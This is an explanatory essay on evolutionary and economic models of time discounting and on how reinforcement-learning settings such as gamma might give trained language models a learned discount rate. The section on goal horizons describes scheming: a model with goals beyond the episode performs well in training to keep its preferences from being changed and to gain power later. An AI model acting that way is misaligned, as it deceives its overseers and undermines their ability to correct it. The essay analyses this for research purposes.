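# What evolutionary theories of time preference say about how training sets an AI's discount rate

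## What is a discount rate, and how could training give a model one?

Suppose a foraging animal can eat six berries from a bush beside it or walk five hours to a hillside with ten. Economists call this an intertemporal choice because the options differ in timing as well as size. An animal that valued later berries as much as early ones would always walk, at least if the walk had no other drawbacks. Most animals and most people give later rewards less weight, which is called time discounting.

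Several fields study discounting, mostly separately. Psychologists and economists measure it in people's choices, and biologists have built models of why natural selection would produce it. Engineers often set a discount by hand in the software for reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which the system tries things out and the software strengthens whatever earned a high score. The question connecting the biology to the engineering is whether training gives a model a time preference of its own and, if so, which features of the training make that preference more or less patient.

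### Discount functions and discount rates

A discount function, D(t), gives the weight of a reward that arrives after a delay t. A reward with no delay has a weight of 1. The value of an option is the size of its reward multiplied by that weight. If an animal values ten berries in five hours the same as six berries now, then D(5) = 0.6.

The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the discount function falls at a given delay, or −D′(t)/D(t). In the berry example, a constant rate of ln(10/6)/5, about 10.2% per hour, makes the two options equally valuable. An animal with a lower (shallower) rate should walk, and one with a higher (steeper) rate should eat what is in front of it.

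Exponential discounting means discounting at a constant rate, so that D(t) = exp(−rt) and each further hour removes the same fraction of the value that remains. Hyperbolic discounting means discounting at a rate that falls as the delay grows. The usual form is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), whose rate is k/(1 + kt). Here are the two side by side, both starting at 10% per day:

| Delay in days | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight | Hyperbolic rate per day |
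|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.091 | 0.9% |

The hyperbolic and exponential curves are nearly the same for delays of a day or two. At a hundred days, the hyperbolic discounter still gives a reward a tenth of its full weight, while the exponential discounter gives it almost none.

The difference in shape affects behaviour. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, imagine a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the stranger offers the same sums in 365 and 366 days, many would rather wait the extra day. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day makes both choices. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth 1.1/1.2, or about $917,000, which is less than a million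 today. Seen from a year away, the smaller sum is worth about $13,500 and the larger about $14,800. So the discounter plans to wait but takes the smaller sum when the 365th day comes, which is called a preference reversal. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference this way, because moving both dates by a year multiplies both values by the same number.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reduces intertemporal choices in biology, economics and machine learning to one rule: wait as long as the reward grows proportionally faster than the discount function falls. In one of its examples, a reward grows linearly with time and the agent discounts at a constant 5% per unit of time. The reward's proportional growth rate is 1/t, which falls to 5% at t = 20, so the agent should collect then. An agent that expects slow proportional growth behaves exactly like one that discounts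 fast, so anyone who wants to infer a discount rate from behaviour, in a pigeon or a language model, has to know what the chooser expects to gain by waiting.

### Why a constant risk acts like a discount

An agent can discount later rewards even if it doesn't care about timing itself, because later rewards sometimes fail to arrive. A rival may strip a hillside of food before a foraging animal gets there, or a hawk may kill the animal on the way.

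Let h be the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the reward disappears, given that it has not disappeared yet. Write S(t) for the probability that the reward is still there at time t. Over a very short further interval dt, a fraction h·dt of that probability goes, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h·dt).

Rearranged, this gives dS/dt = −hS. The only function that starts at 1 and always falls in proportion to itself at rate h is

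S(t) = exp(−ht).

A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff, so a reward of size R that survives to time t with probability exp(−ht) is worth R × exp(−ht) to it. This is exponential discounting, with the hazard rate h as the discount rate. The ten distant berries are worth about nine at a hazard of 2% per hour, so the animal should walk, but they are worth only 4.7 at 15% per hour, so it should stay.

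If the hazard varies with time, the same steps give a discount rate at each delay equal to the hazard at that delay. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that only a constant hazard is memoryless. Under a constant hazard, a reward that has lasted a year is as likely to survive the next day as one promised this morning, so an agent that decided to wait has no reason to change its mind just because time has passed. Uncertainty about the size of the hazard removes this property and can make discounting hyperbolic.

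Games and computer simulations advance in steps, and there the algebra is simpler still. Suppose that a run of activity ends with probability h before each new step. It reaches the step n steps ahead with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, so an agent that simply adds up its rewards can expect

r₀ + (1 − h)r₁ + (1 − h)²r₂ + …

If a run has probability h of ending at each step, the agent's expected total reward is the same as in a run that never ends but where rewards are multiplied by 1 − h for every step of delay. A 5% chance of ending per step is therefore equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95, or a continuous discount rate of −ln 0.95, about 5.1% per step. Fedus and colleagues state that this equality holds for every action in every state, whatever the agent does afterwards, provided the risk is the same everywhere. If a careful route is less likely to be cut short than a careless one, no single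 discount factor can represent the risk on both.

### Reward, policy, episode and gamma

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into a probability for each possible action. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network. An episode is a stretch of activity whose reward the training algorithm uses to update the agent's behaviour in that stretch. After each episode or batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that were followed by high reward more probable.

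When rewards come at different times, the training discount factor determines what counts as "followed by high reward". It is a number between 0 and 1, written gamma, and the algorithm multiplies each reward by gamma once for every step between the action and the reward. If gamma is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after an action adds about 0.35 to the credit for that action, compared with the full 1 if gamma is 1.

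Gamma can strongly shape a policy, as it does in Pathworld, a toy environment that Fedus and colleagues built. The agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path number i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i. If gamma is 0.9, the best choice is path 2, which takes four steps. If gamma is 0.99, the best choice is path 7, which takes forty-nine. If gamma is 1, the agent should take the longest path.

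The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language models as follows. The model is the policy. Each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the situation it observes is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. An episode is one complete response. The reward is usually a single number at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. In tasks with no fixed end, gamma has to be below 1 or the sum of rewards can grow without limit. A response always ends, so gamma can be 1, and the survey reports that nearly all training software for language models uses that value.

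Some researchers have tried lower values, and their results show that gamma affects how the trained model behaves. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to carry out multi-step errands across simulated applications. With gamma at 0.95, their models with 4 and 9 billion parameters finished in 9% and 20% fewer steps than models trained by a standard undiscounted method. Among successful attempts at the same errand, discounting gives the early steps of a long attempt less credit than the early steps of a short one, so training favours short attempts. But the lower gamma also reduced accuracy, mostly on the medium and hard errands, which need many steps. Raising gamma back to 1 increased the completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points at three model sizes, though the 3-point gain is not much larger than the spread between training runs.

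The effect can be harmless when a model takes more steps than a task needs. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports answers to school mathematics problems that were 22% shorter for one model and 13% shorter for another, with no significant change in accuracy. These figures are favourable by construction, because they come from the discounted setting that gave the shortest answers without hurting accuracy in training. In an experiment from *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, a small model had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" and "smaller". Lower values of gamma moved its number of guesses towards the 5.6 or so that a player needs when halving the range each time.

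### Gamma, learned discounting and the horizon of a goal

Gamma is a setting in the training software. The finished model doesn't contain that number, only the tendencies that training strengthened. So a model trained with a gamma of 0.95 doesn't necessarily discount the future by 5% per step, and a model trained with a gamma of 1 isn't necessarily perfectly patient.

Learned discounting means the trade-offs between sooner and later outcomes that the trained model itself makes, whatever gamma was. Researchers can measure it as they do in pigeons, by offering many choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later and finding where the preference switches. The shorter attempts in the experiments above are weak evidence of learned discounting. A model may have learned to work quickly on one kind of task and still, when asked to plan an investment, prefer the option that pays more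 in ten years. In the guessing game, taking fewer turns is simply better play. Training can also favor sooner outcomes when gamma is 1. Yang and colleagues describe a method that gives zero reward to any response longer than a set limit and tightens the limit each round, so anything the model would have achieved after the limit earns no reward, even if gamma stays at 1 throughout.

The horizon of a model's goals, or how far into the future the outcomes it pursues lie, is another separate matter. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems might come to care about the long run, uses an imaginary stamp collector whose trainers reward it each evening for that day's stamps, so an episode lasts one day. Two such collectors could both be trained with a gamma of 1 and both be willing to pass up five stamps at noon for eight at dusk. But one might want as many stamps as possible today, and the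 other as many as possible ever. They act alike and earn the same reward except when effort spent today would yield stamps tomorrow. If that opportunity never arises in training, the rewards cannot distinguish between them.

The second collector has a beyond-episode goal, meaning one about outcomes after the episode, which training on that episode does not directly reward. This gives it a reason to care how training affects it. If it wants only blue stamps, it may do well to gather every colour while the trainers are scoring it, so that the nightly update doesn't change its preference for blue. A collector that cares only about today has no reason to do this. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word "schemers" for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. It counts beyond-episode goals as one requirement for scheming, along with the model understanding that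 it is in training and good performance being a sensible way to gain power.

Discount rates matter here because the payoff of such a strategy comes late. Suppose a model carries its learned discounting past the end of the episode, and the payoff is 200 steps further on. At a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the payoff keeps less than 0.004% of its weight, and almost any immediate loss would outweigh it. At 0.999, it keeps 82%. A model could therefore have a goal with no end date and still discount the future too steeply to act on that goal strategically.

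### Why look to evolution

Natural selection shaped how willing animals are to wait, because it preserved whatever tendencies left more descendants. It is the best-studied process that has produced time preferences by selection, and biologists have modeled it mathematically. Life history theory, the branch of biology concerned with how organisms time their growth, reproduction and death, derives the discount rate as the sum of the population growth rate and the mortality rate. Tannira and Bettencourt contrast this with machine learning, which mostly treats the discount factor as a setting to pick for computational convenience.

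A trained model's discounting, like the pigeon's, would be a by-product of whatever behavior succeeded, so the biological models are a reasonable place to look for predictions. Mortality corresponds fairly clearly to the chance that an episode ends before the reward comes. Population growth has a less clear counterpart. It matters in biology because early offspring have offspring of their own, but when an algorithm adjusts a single network, nothing obviously reproduces.

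## How does natural selection produce a discount rate?

Early offspring start breeding sooner, so a parent that postpones a birth needs extra offspring to make up for the lost head start. The number of extra offspring needed works as a discount factor. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, the economists Robson and Samuelson (2008) derived this factor using only a count of births and deaths. They began with bad luck that strikes individuals independently, then added droughts and epidemics that strike many at once.

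### Counting a population by age

In one model, each animal in a large population has a single parent and inherits its breeding schedule. The schedule gives the expected number of offspring at each age: x₁ at age one, x₂ at age two, and so on up to a last fertile age. Every year the adults breed, and then each animal, newborns included, survives to the next year with probability S. The model doesn't count animals past the last fertile age. Life after breeding has no effect on population growth, so a mutant that gave up all of it for a tiny gain in fertility would spread.

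Take a type with two fertile ages and call its members early breeders. They average 1 offspring at age one and 0.75 at age two, and S is 0.8. With N₁ and N₂ for the numbers of one- and two-year-olds, the population changes like this:

N₁(next year) = S × (x₁N₁ + x₂N₂)

N₂(next year) = S × N₁

Biologists arrange the multipliers in a grid, the Leslie matrix, with a row for each present age and a column for each age next year:

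| | One-year-olds next year | Two-year-olds next year |
|---|---|---|
| Per one-year-old now | Sx₁ = 0.8 | S = 0.8 |
| Per two-year-old now | Sx₂ = 0.6 | 0 |

Multiplying the population by this matrix again and again moves it forward a year at a time. Here is what happens to a hundred one-year-olds:

| Year | One-year-olds | Two-year-olds | Total | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
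| 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 112 | 64 | 176 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 128 | 90 | 218 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 156 | 102 | 259 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 186 | 125 | 311 | 1.20 |

The yearly growth factor fluctuates at first and then settles at 1.2, with three one-year-olds for every two two-year-olds. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices, guarantees that growth and the age mix settle from any starting mix of ages, as long as the animals can breed at two neighbouring ages. The settled growth factor, φ, is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In the model, natural selection means only that when several types live side by side, the type with the largest φ eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

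### From growth to discounting

Once the mix of ages has settled, every age group grows by φ each year. The two-year-olds are the survivors of last year's one-year-olds, so there are S/φ of them for each one-year-old alive now. Putting that into the equation for N₁ and dividing both sides by SN₁ gives

φ/S = x₁ + x₂ × (S/φ).

Write F for φ/S, the growth factor divided by the survival rate. Then F = x₁ + x₂/F, and the same steps with more ages give the characteristic equation:

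F = x₁ + x₂/F + x₃/F² + x₄/F³ + …

For the early breeders, F is 1.5, since 1 + 0.75/1.5 = 1.5. φ is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, as in the table.

The right-hand side is a discounted sum of births, in which each year of delay divides a birth's weight by F. When F is 1.5, a parent that gives up one offspring this year needs 1.5 next year to break even. Late breeders that average 0.5 offspring at age one and 1.5 at age two have more offspring over a full life than the early breeders, 2 against 1.75, but their F is also 1.5, so they grow no faster. If they averaged 1.4 offspring at age two, they would still have more over a full life, but their population would multiply by only 1.459 a year. Starting from equal numbers, the early breeders would outnumber them about sixteen to one after a century.

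Taking logarithms turns the factor into a rate:

ln F = ln φ − ln S.

The first term is the population growth rate and the second, −ln S, is the death rate. For the early breeders, these are 18.2% and 22.3% per year, which add up to a discount rate of 40.5%. The rate is the same at every age, so the discounting is exponential. A parent that waits a year to reproduce may die first. If it survives, its offspring make up a smaller share of the population, which has grown by a fifth. Tannira and Bettencourt describe this smaller share as dilution. In their calculation for a human-like species, a given percentage rise in fertility adds most to growth at about age 26.4, slightly before fertility peaks at 27.2.

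An animal doesn't need to calculate anything to have a discount rate, which is an observer's description of the behaviour that selection produces. Robson and Samuelson treat births as the basis for preferences over everything else. If fertility at a given age depends mainly on what the animal eats at that age, its choices between food now and food later should follow the same discounting as births. This inference is harder to make when food eaten today also affects fertility years later.

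A further difficulty with people is that hunter-gatherers had to eat most food soon after getting it, so they could hardly save or borrow. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, answer that food could still move between ages. Adults in these societies feed children for many years, and the children produce a surplus as adults. When all ages share food freely, the allocation that maximises growth looks like the choice of someone who can borrow and save over a lifetime and discounts at the growth rate plus the death rate.

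### Why a higher death rate can leave patience unchanged

S does not appear on its own in the characteristic equation, so F depends only on the fertilities. If a new predator halves everyone's survival from 0.8 to 0.4, the early breeders' death rate rises from 22.3% to 91.6% per year, but their growth rate falls from 18.2% to −51.1%. Their discount rate is the sum of the two, so it stays at 40.5%.

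This is consistent with the earlier result that a hazard adds its full size to the discount rate, because the sooner option differs between the two cases. A later hazard can't take away berries that an animal has already eaten, but an offspring produced today has to live through the same dangerous year as a parent that waits.

We can check this by following both options for two years. An offspring produced now must survive both years, so it is alive at the end with probability S². An offspring produced next year is also alive at the end with probability S², because its parent must survive the first year and it must survive the second. These probabilities cancel when we compare the two options. The early offspring is worth more because it has already bred once. For each late offspring alive at the end, there is one two-year-old from the early option and, on average, one of that two-year-old's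 young. The two-year-old has half the reproductive value of a one-year-old, since it has only its last, less fertile season left. Together, the two-year-old and its young are worth 1.5 one-year-olds, which is F.

Robson and Robalino describe the same discount rate as the growth rate of a hypothetical copy of the population in which nothing dies before the last fertile age. This copy grows by F each year. Deaths that strike all ages equally would shrink it without changing its mix of ages.

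Biologists who study ageing have found another form of the same cancellation. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* shows that extra deaths at a rate unrelated to age leave the strength of selection at each age unchanged. This contradicts a common explanation of why bodies decline, which holds that selection does little to keep old animals healthy because few wild animals live to be old, and that more deaths from outside causes should make the decline steeper. *Interaction Mortality* gives the general reason selection doesn't change, which is that a danger that affects every strategy equally improves none of them relative to the others.

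The cancellation depends on the extra deaths falling equally on all ages. If the predator takes only adults, one-year-olds might survive with probability 0.4 while newborns still survive with probability 0.8. The early breeders' population then grows by a factor of about 1.03 a year, and they should demand 2.58 later offspring for each one they give up at age one, instead of 1.5. They should demand more because a parent who waits is now more likely to die during the year than an offspring born early. In general, the discount rate between one age and the next is the population growth rate plus the death rate over that year. Robson and Samuelson therefore expect steeper discounting in small children and in the old, whose death rates are high. They add that old people who can pass resources to their descendants may discount less steeply than their own prospects suggest.

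### Crowding

No population can grow by 20% a year for long. When food or nesting sites run short, either more animals die or fewer are born, and the effect of an added danger depends on which of these happens.

Suppose crowding kills equally at all ages until the population of early breeders stops growing. Zero growth means φ is 1. F is still 1.5, so overall survival must settle at 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If a predator then starts killing animals of all ages, the rest have more food and fewer starve. Overall survival returns to 0.67, and the discount factor never changes.

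Now suppose crowding cuts fertility at all ages by the same proportion and leaves survival alone. Zero growth again means that φ is 1, so F is 1/S. A rise in the death rate can't lower long-run growth, because fertility recovers until growth is back at zero. The whole rise goes into the discount rate. This is how many offspring an early breeder should want next year in exchange for one this year, before and after a predator reduces the survival rate (apart from any deaths due to crowding) from 0.8 to 0.7:

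| | Survival 0.8 | Survival 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No crowding | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Crowding kills equally at all ages | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Crowding cuts all births equally | 1.25 | 1.43 |

The difference can decide which type wins. The late breeders with fertilities of 0.5 and 1.4 lose to the early breeders in the first two rows, regardless of the predator. In the third row they win when survival is 0.8 and lose when it is 0.7, so in that row the predator does select for impatience.

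*Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* makes the same distinction for the age at which animals mature and how much effort they put into repairing their bodies. Added deaths leave these traits unchanged only if crowding acts uniformly on survival. Crowding that kills juveniles is mathematically equivalent to crowding that reduces fertility, so added deaths also change these traits in species where shortages mainly kill the young. *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, a review of the evidence on ants and other animals, adds that crowding that mainly kills older animals can have the opposite effect, favouring slower and longer lives.

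The human population must have stayed nearly level over most of prehistory, since even slow growth compounds enormously over a million years. Robson and Robalino conclude that the ancestral discount rate should have been close to the ancestral death rate, at least if risks were independent. They suggest testing this across countries. Surveys find Swedes patient and Egyptians impatient, for example, so one could check whether Egypt's past population had higher mortality and fertility. Finding that it did would not show that danger causes impatience. F equals 1/S in any population of constant size, so high mortality and steep discounting should go together even where crowding acts on survival and high fertility causes both.

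Patience may also adjust within a lifetime. Robson and Robalino show that when the environment changes rarely and animals can detect the change, a type that adjusts its behaviour to current conditions outgrows any type with a fixed rule. Robson and Samuelson cite a Chicago study by Margo Wilson and Martin Daly, which found that women had children earlier in neighbourhoods where more people died young. This correlation fits such an adjustment, but the neighbourhoods also differed in many other ways.

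### Disasters that strike everyone

So far, each animal's luck has been independent of the others', and in a large population such luck averages out. The effects of a hard winter or an epidemic don't average out, because they hit much of the population in the same year. Economists call this aggregate risk, as opposed to idiosyncratic risk, such as the risk of a fall or an infected wound.

The effect on growth is easiest to see in a population whose members breed once, have two offspring each and die. Suppose each offspring has an even chance of a sheltered spot, where it survives with probability 0.9, or an exposed one, where it survives with probability 0.1. If each offspring's spot is independent of the others', half of all offspring survive every year and the growth factor is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the weather gives all offspring the same survival probability in a given year, 0.9 or 0.1, the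 population multiplies by 1.8 in good years and by 0.2 in bad ones. Over a good year and a bad year it multiplies by 0.36, so its long-run growth factor is √0.36 = 0.6 per year.

After five good years and five bad ones, a population of a million animals has shrunk to about 6,000. The average over many populations with the same odds each year is still a million, but only because about one in a thousand has ten good years in a row and grows to more than 350 million animals. Long-run growth follows the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors, which is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever the factors vary.

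Now let the same kind of shock strike a population with several fertile ages, and let it strike all ages equally. Every year's Leslie matrix is then the matrix of the deathless population multiplied by that year's survival rate. The survival rates come out of the long product as ordinary numbers, leaving

long-run growth rate = ln F + the average of ln S.

A breeding schedule affects only the first term, so selection still favours whichever schedule has the largest F, and the discount rate is still ln F. For example, the early breeders might have a survival rate of 0.9 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. If deaths were independent at the mean rate of 0.7, the population would grow by a factor of 1.05 a year. With shared shocks, it grows by a factor of only 1.006. The discount rate is 40.5% in both cases. But with shared shocks, adding the growth rate to the death rate at mean survival gives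 only 36.3%, which is about 4 percentage points too low.

Shared risk thus creates a gap by lowering growth, without making anyone more impatient. Collins (2013), in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, argues that people should discount for the good years, when the population is growing, and so have a higher discount rate than under independent risk. This holds when comparing two populations with the same long-run growth. But if the populations instead have the same fertilities and mean survival rate, shared and independent deaths lead to the same discount rate.

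Robson and Samuelson wanted to explain why people seem more impatient than mortality and near-zero growth predict, and Robson and Robalino work through a human example. In their example, women can bear children from age 15 to 45 and have a 15% chance of bearing a daughter in each of those years, a figure based on the Ache of Paraguay. With no deaths before 45, the population would grow by 5.5% a year, so the discount rate is 5.5%. Long-run growth falls to zero if the death rate is about 2% in ordinary years and each year brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that only 3% survive. The catastrophe adds at most one percentage point to a person's yearly chance of dying, bringing it to about 3%, but it takes 3.5 points off long-run growth. The population grows by 3.5% a year for about a century, then collapses, and the pattern repeats.

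Such catastrophes would have to be frequent as well as severe. Robson and Robalino point to genetic evidence that the ancestors of modern humans fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But that is a single collapse, and their example requires one every hundred years or so. The population also stayed small for about 100,000 years afterwards, whereas in the model growth resumes at once. They offer a milder alternative, a 5% yearly chance of losing half the population, which would happen every twenty years on average.

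The size of the gap also depends on how one averages deaths. In the example with survival of 0.9 and 0.5, the continuous yearly death rates, −ln S, are 10.5% and 69.3%. Their mean is 39.9%, and adding 0.6% for growth gives exactly the discount rate of 40.5%. Growth plus mortality is too low only if one averages the fraction of animals that survive before converting it to a death rate, as a demographer would to find an individual's average chance of dying.

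*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) takes up a broader version of this point, made by the economists Robatto and Szentes. If a population grows continuously and births and deaths don't depend on age, shared variation in its growth rate leaves long-run growth the same as a constant rate equal to the mean. The same variation looks harmful when one averages growth factors and neutral when one averages growth rates. When births and deaths do depend on age, and changes are rare and lasting, shared variation in death rates raises growth above what the mean rates would give. Shared variation in fertility raises growth if it affects young ages and lowers it if it affects old ones.

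The rule that shared risk slows growth also holds only if each year's survival rates are independent of the previous year's. Suppose animals breed only at age two, and years in which each leaves eight surviving young alternate strictly with years in which it leaves none. Animals that reach age two in the good years multiply eightfold every two years, but they would multiply only fourfold if they left the average of four young every year.

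Some laboratory evidence suggests that people treat shared risk differently from risk they face alone. Robson and Robalino describe experiments by Oprea and Robalino in which participants stacked boxes for money and lost everything if a laser, fired at a random height, hit the stack. Participants built slightly lower stacks when the same shot also decided the earnings of thirty other people, even if their choice had no effect on those people. Conventional theory predicts no difference. The small effect supports the account of shared risk, but the experiments measured caution, so they don't test what the account implies about patience.

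Shared risk can affect patience more directly if the goal is something other than relative growth. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a family line that maximises the expected total wellbeing of all its members. Its discount rate is the individual death rate plus the risk of human extinction, minus the birth rate. If births replace deaths, only the extinction risk remains, because new births can make up for individual deaths but not for the loss of everyone. Extinction risk lowers the family line's expected total, but in Robson and Samuelson's framework, an extinction risk that no type could influence would not affect patience, because selection only ranks types against each other and extinction would end the patient and impatient types together.

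### Shocks that differ by age

Robson and Samuelson add to the common shock small shocks that affect some ages more than others, such as a drought that kills more of the young or an epidemic that kills more of the old. They assume that these small shocks are equally variable at every age, and that the correlation between any two ages is the same and less than perfect. The discount rate then falls with age instead of staying constant, so an animal is more impatient about the step from age one to two than about the step from age five to six.

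A population's total reproductive value fluctuates from year to year. These fluctuations lower its long-run growth rate by roughly half the variance of its proportional growth, so anything that adds to the variance slows long-run growth. To reproduce at age two, an animal must survive the shock to one-year-olds, and to reproduce at age three, it must also survive the shock to two-year-olds. Each year of delay exposes the birth to one more shock, which slows growth more if a lot of other reproduction depends on the same shock. Much more reproduction depends on the survival of young animals than of old ones, because young animals have most of their breeding ahead of them.

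In the simplest case, F is 1, there would otherwise be no discounting, and an animal is equally fertile at ages one, two and three. When it is about to turn two, it has two-thirds of its fertility ahead, and when it is about to turn three, it has one-third. The extra loss from postponing a birth from age one to two is therefore twice that from postponing it from two to three.

A discount rate that falls with age resembles hyperbolic discounting but doesn't produce preference reversals. Suppose the rate is 10% between ages one and two and 5% between ages nine and ten. At age one, an animal wants about 10% more to wait until age two, but only about 5% more to delay a reward from age nine to age ten. When it reaches nine, it still accepts 5%, because its rate depends on its age. A hyperbolic discounter would by then want about 10%, because its rate depends on how far away the reward is. Testing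 a young animal once can't distinguish the two, so an experimenter would have to offer the same pair of dated rewards again later.

The falling pattern also depends on which ages the shocks affect. Robson and Samuelson construct a case in which only newborns face shared shocks, and these differ with the parent's age, perhaps because older parents are larger and produce sturdier young. If all ages are equally fertile and other survival rates are constant, the discount rate in this case rises with age.

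The reason is easiest to see in a population where F is above 1. Younger parents are then more numerous and produce more of each year's newborns, so a bad year for their young does the most damage to growth, which reduces the advantage of breeding early. The reduction is largest at the youngest ages, where the share of births falls most steeply from one age to the next, and it shrinks later. The animal is therefore more patient when young than later in life. Robson and Samuelson use this case to show that the shape of discounting depends on which individuals share which risks, and don't present it as realistic. They consider the conditions that make the rate fall with age plausible but far from universal.

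## When does delayed reproduction select for patience?

Early offspring have a head start, yet elephants and people wait many years to breed. They use the time to grow or learn, and a bigger or more skilled parent can raise more young each year. The models so far took each type's breeding schedule as given. To explain why an animal would delay breeding, a model must make the number of young depend on how long the animal waits.

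### The best age to mature

Tannira and Bettencourt work out the best age to mature in a simple case. An animal has no young until it matures at age M, then has m(M) young every year for the rest of its life. m(M) increases with M because an animal that matures later has grown for longer. Juveniles die at a rate j per year and adults at a rate d, and the population grows at a rate r.

With births discounted at the growth rate plus the death rate, as before, the births of a lifetime add up to 1 once the population's mix of ages has settled:

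1 = m(M) × exp(−(r + j)M) / (r + d).

The exponential is the discount for the wait until maturity. Dividing by r + d adds up the adult years, because m young a year, discounted at r + d, are worth m/(r + d) in total. Taking logarithms gives

ln m(M) − (r + j)M − ln(r + d) = 0.

The best M makes r as large as possible, so a small change in M leaves r where it is. We can therefore differentiate with r held constant:

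m′(M)/m(M) = r + j.

The animal should keep waiting as long as the percentage growth rate of its yearly number of young exceeds the population growth rate plus the juvenile death rate.

The adult death rate drops out because M doesn't appear in its term. An animal that matures at four and one that matures at five have the same average length of adult life ahead of them, so adult deaths cut both payoffs by the same fraction. The extra year of waiting is spent as a juvenile, so only the juvenile risk applies to it.

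If each year of waiting adds 0.1 to the number of young produced per year, then m(M) = 0.1M, the proportional growth of m is 1/M, and the best age to mature is 1/(r + j). When juveniles die at 20% a year and adults at 10%, a type that matures at age two grows by 2.7% a year, one that matures at four by 4.8%, and one that matures at eight by 2.9%. Four is almost exactly the best age because the number of young produced per year is then growing by 25%, close to the 24.8% discount rate for the wait.

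This is how the best age, in years, changes when more animals die:

| | No crowding | Crowding cuts all births equally |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles die at 20%, adults at 10% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Juvenile death rate rises to 30% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Adult death rate rises to 20% | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Both rise by 10 points | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Without crowding, extra adult deaths favor waiting longer to breed, because they slow the population's growth and so reduce the gain from starting early. When both death rates rise together, the changes in growth and mortality cancel, as before. Tannira and Bettencourt write that higher mortality shifts breeding to younger ages, but when the added deaths strike all ages equally, this happens only if crowding cuts births or kills the young. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (2026), which brings maturation time into evolutionary game theory, includes this kind of crowding because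 young animals compete for a limited number of nest sites.

The rule also makes a prediction that biologists can check across species. If the yearly number of young is proportional to the age at maturity raised to some exponent, the age at maturity multiplied by the juvenile death rate should equal that exponent in a population of constant size. *Optimal timing of first reproduction in parasitic nematodes* derives this for worms that grow inside a host before they reproduce. Among these worms, a species whose young die twice as fast should mature in half the time.

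A species that keeps growing for longer will breed later at the same discount rate, so late breeding alone isn't evidence of a low rate. But a long childhood can also lower the rate itself. If the women in Robson and Robalino's example could bear children from ages 5 to 35 instead of 15 to 45, with the same yearly chance of a daughter, their discount rate would be about 9% instead of 5.5%, because generations would be shorter. This effect works through population growth, so it disappears where crowding reduces births until the population stops growing.

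### Growing or breeding

Real animals don't only choose a date. They divide their energy between tissue and young all the time. In Tannira and Bettencourt's version of this problem, an animal of mass w has P(w) units of energy to spend each year after upkeep. Another unit of tissue raises that income by P′(w) per year, which is the return on growth. If the number of young is proportional to the energy spent on them, the animal should put everything into growth until

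P′(w) = r + μ,

where μ is the death rate, now the same at all ages. From then on it should put everything into breeding. If large clutches survive less well, so that each extra unit spent on young brings less than the last, growth and breeding overlap instead.

To get an adult size from this, they use a standard growth model in which intake rises with mass to the power 3/4 and upkeep rises in proportion to mass. With A and B for the two constants, P(w) = Aw^(3/4) − Bw, and growth should stop at

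w = [3A / (4(B + r + μ))]⁴.

Because of the fourth power, small changes in the discount rate make large differences in the best adult weight. If upkeep is 0.3 per year, raising the discount rate from 10% to 20% lowers that weight by 59%. The smaller adult has about 64% as much energy each year for its young.

A growing animal has a further reason to be impatient about food. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, point out that an animal that eats now can turn the meal into tissue, which helps it gather more. If it waits, it loses that extra income, even if the later meal is certain to come. If size affects income but not survival, their equations imply that a growing animal should discount food at P′(w), the return on growth. With the same upkeep and an adult discount rate of 10%, an animal should discount food at 50% a year when it is a sixteenth of its adult weight, about 27%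 at a quarter, and 10% at full size.

Mortality doesn't add to these figures. If the young animal dies, it loses the tissue it built from the early meal as well as the later meal, so the risk of death doesn't favor either one. The animal is impatient because early gains compound, as they would for a trained agent in a game where early resources multiply. Growth therefore makes an animal delay breeding but also makes it unwilling to wait for food.

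### Saving for descendants

Parents can also give something up so that their descendants have more. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled selection among people who inherit their willingness to work and save, in an environment that can support only a limited population. The people who prevail act as if maximising the sum of each generation's wellbeing per head, without discounting later generations.

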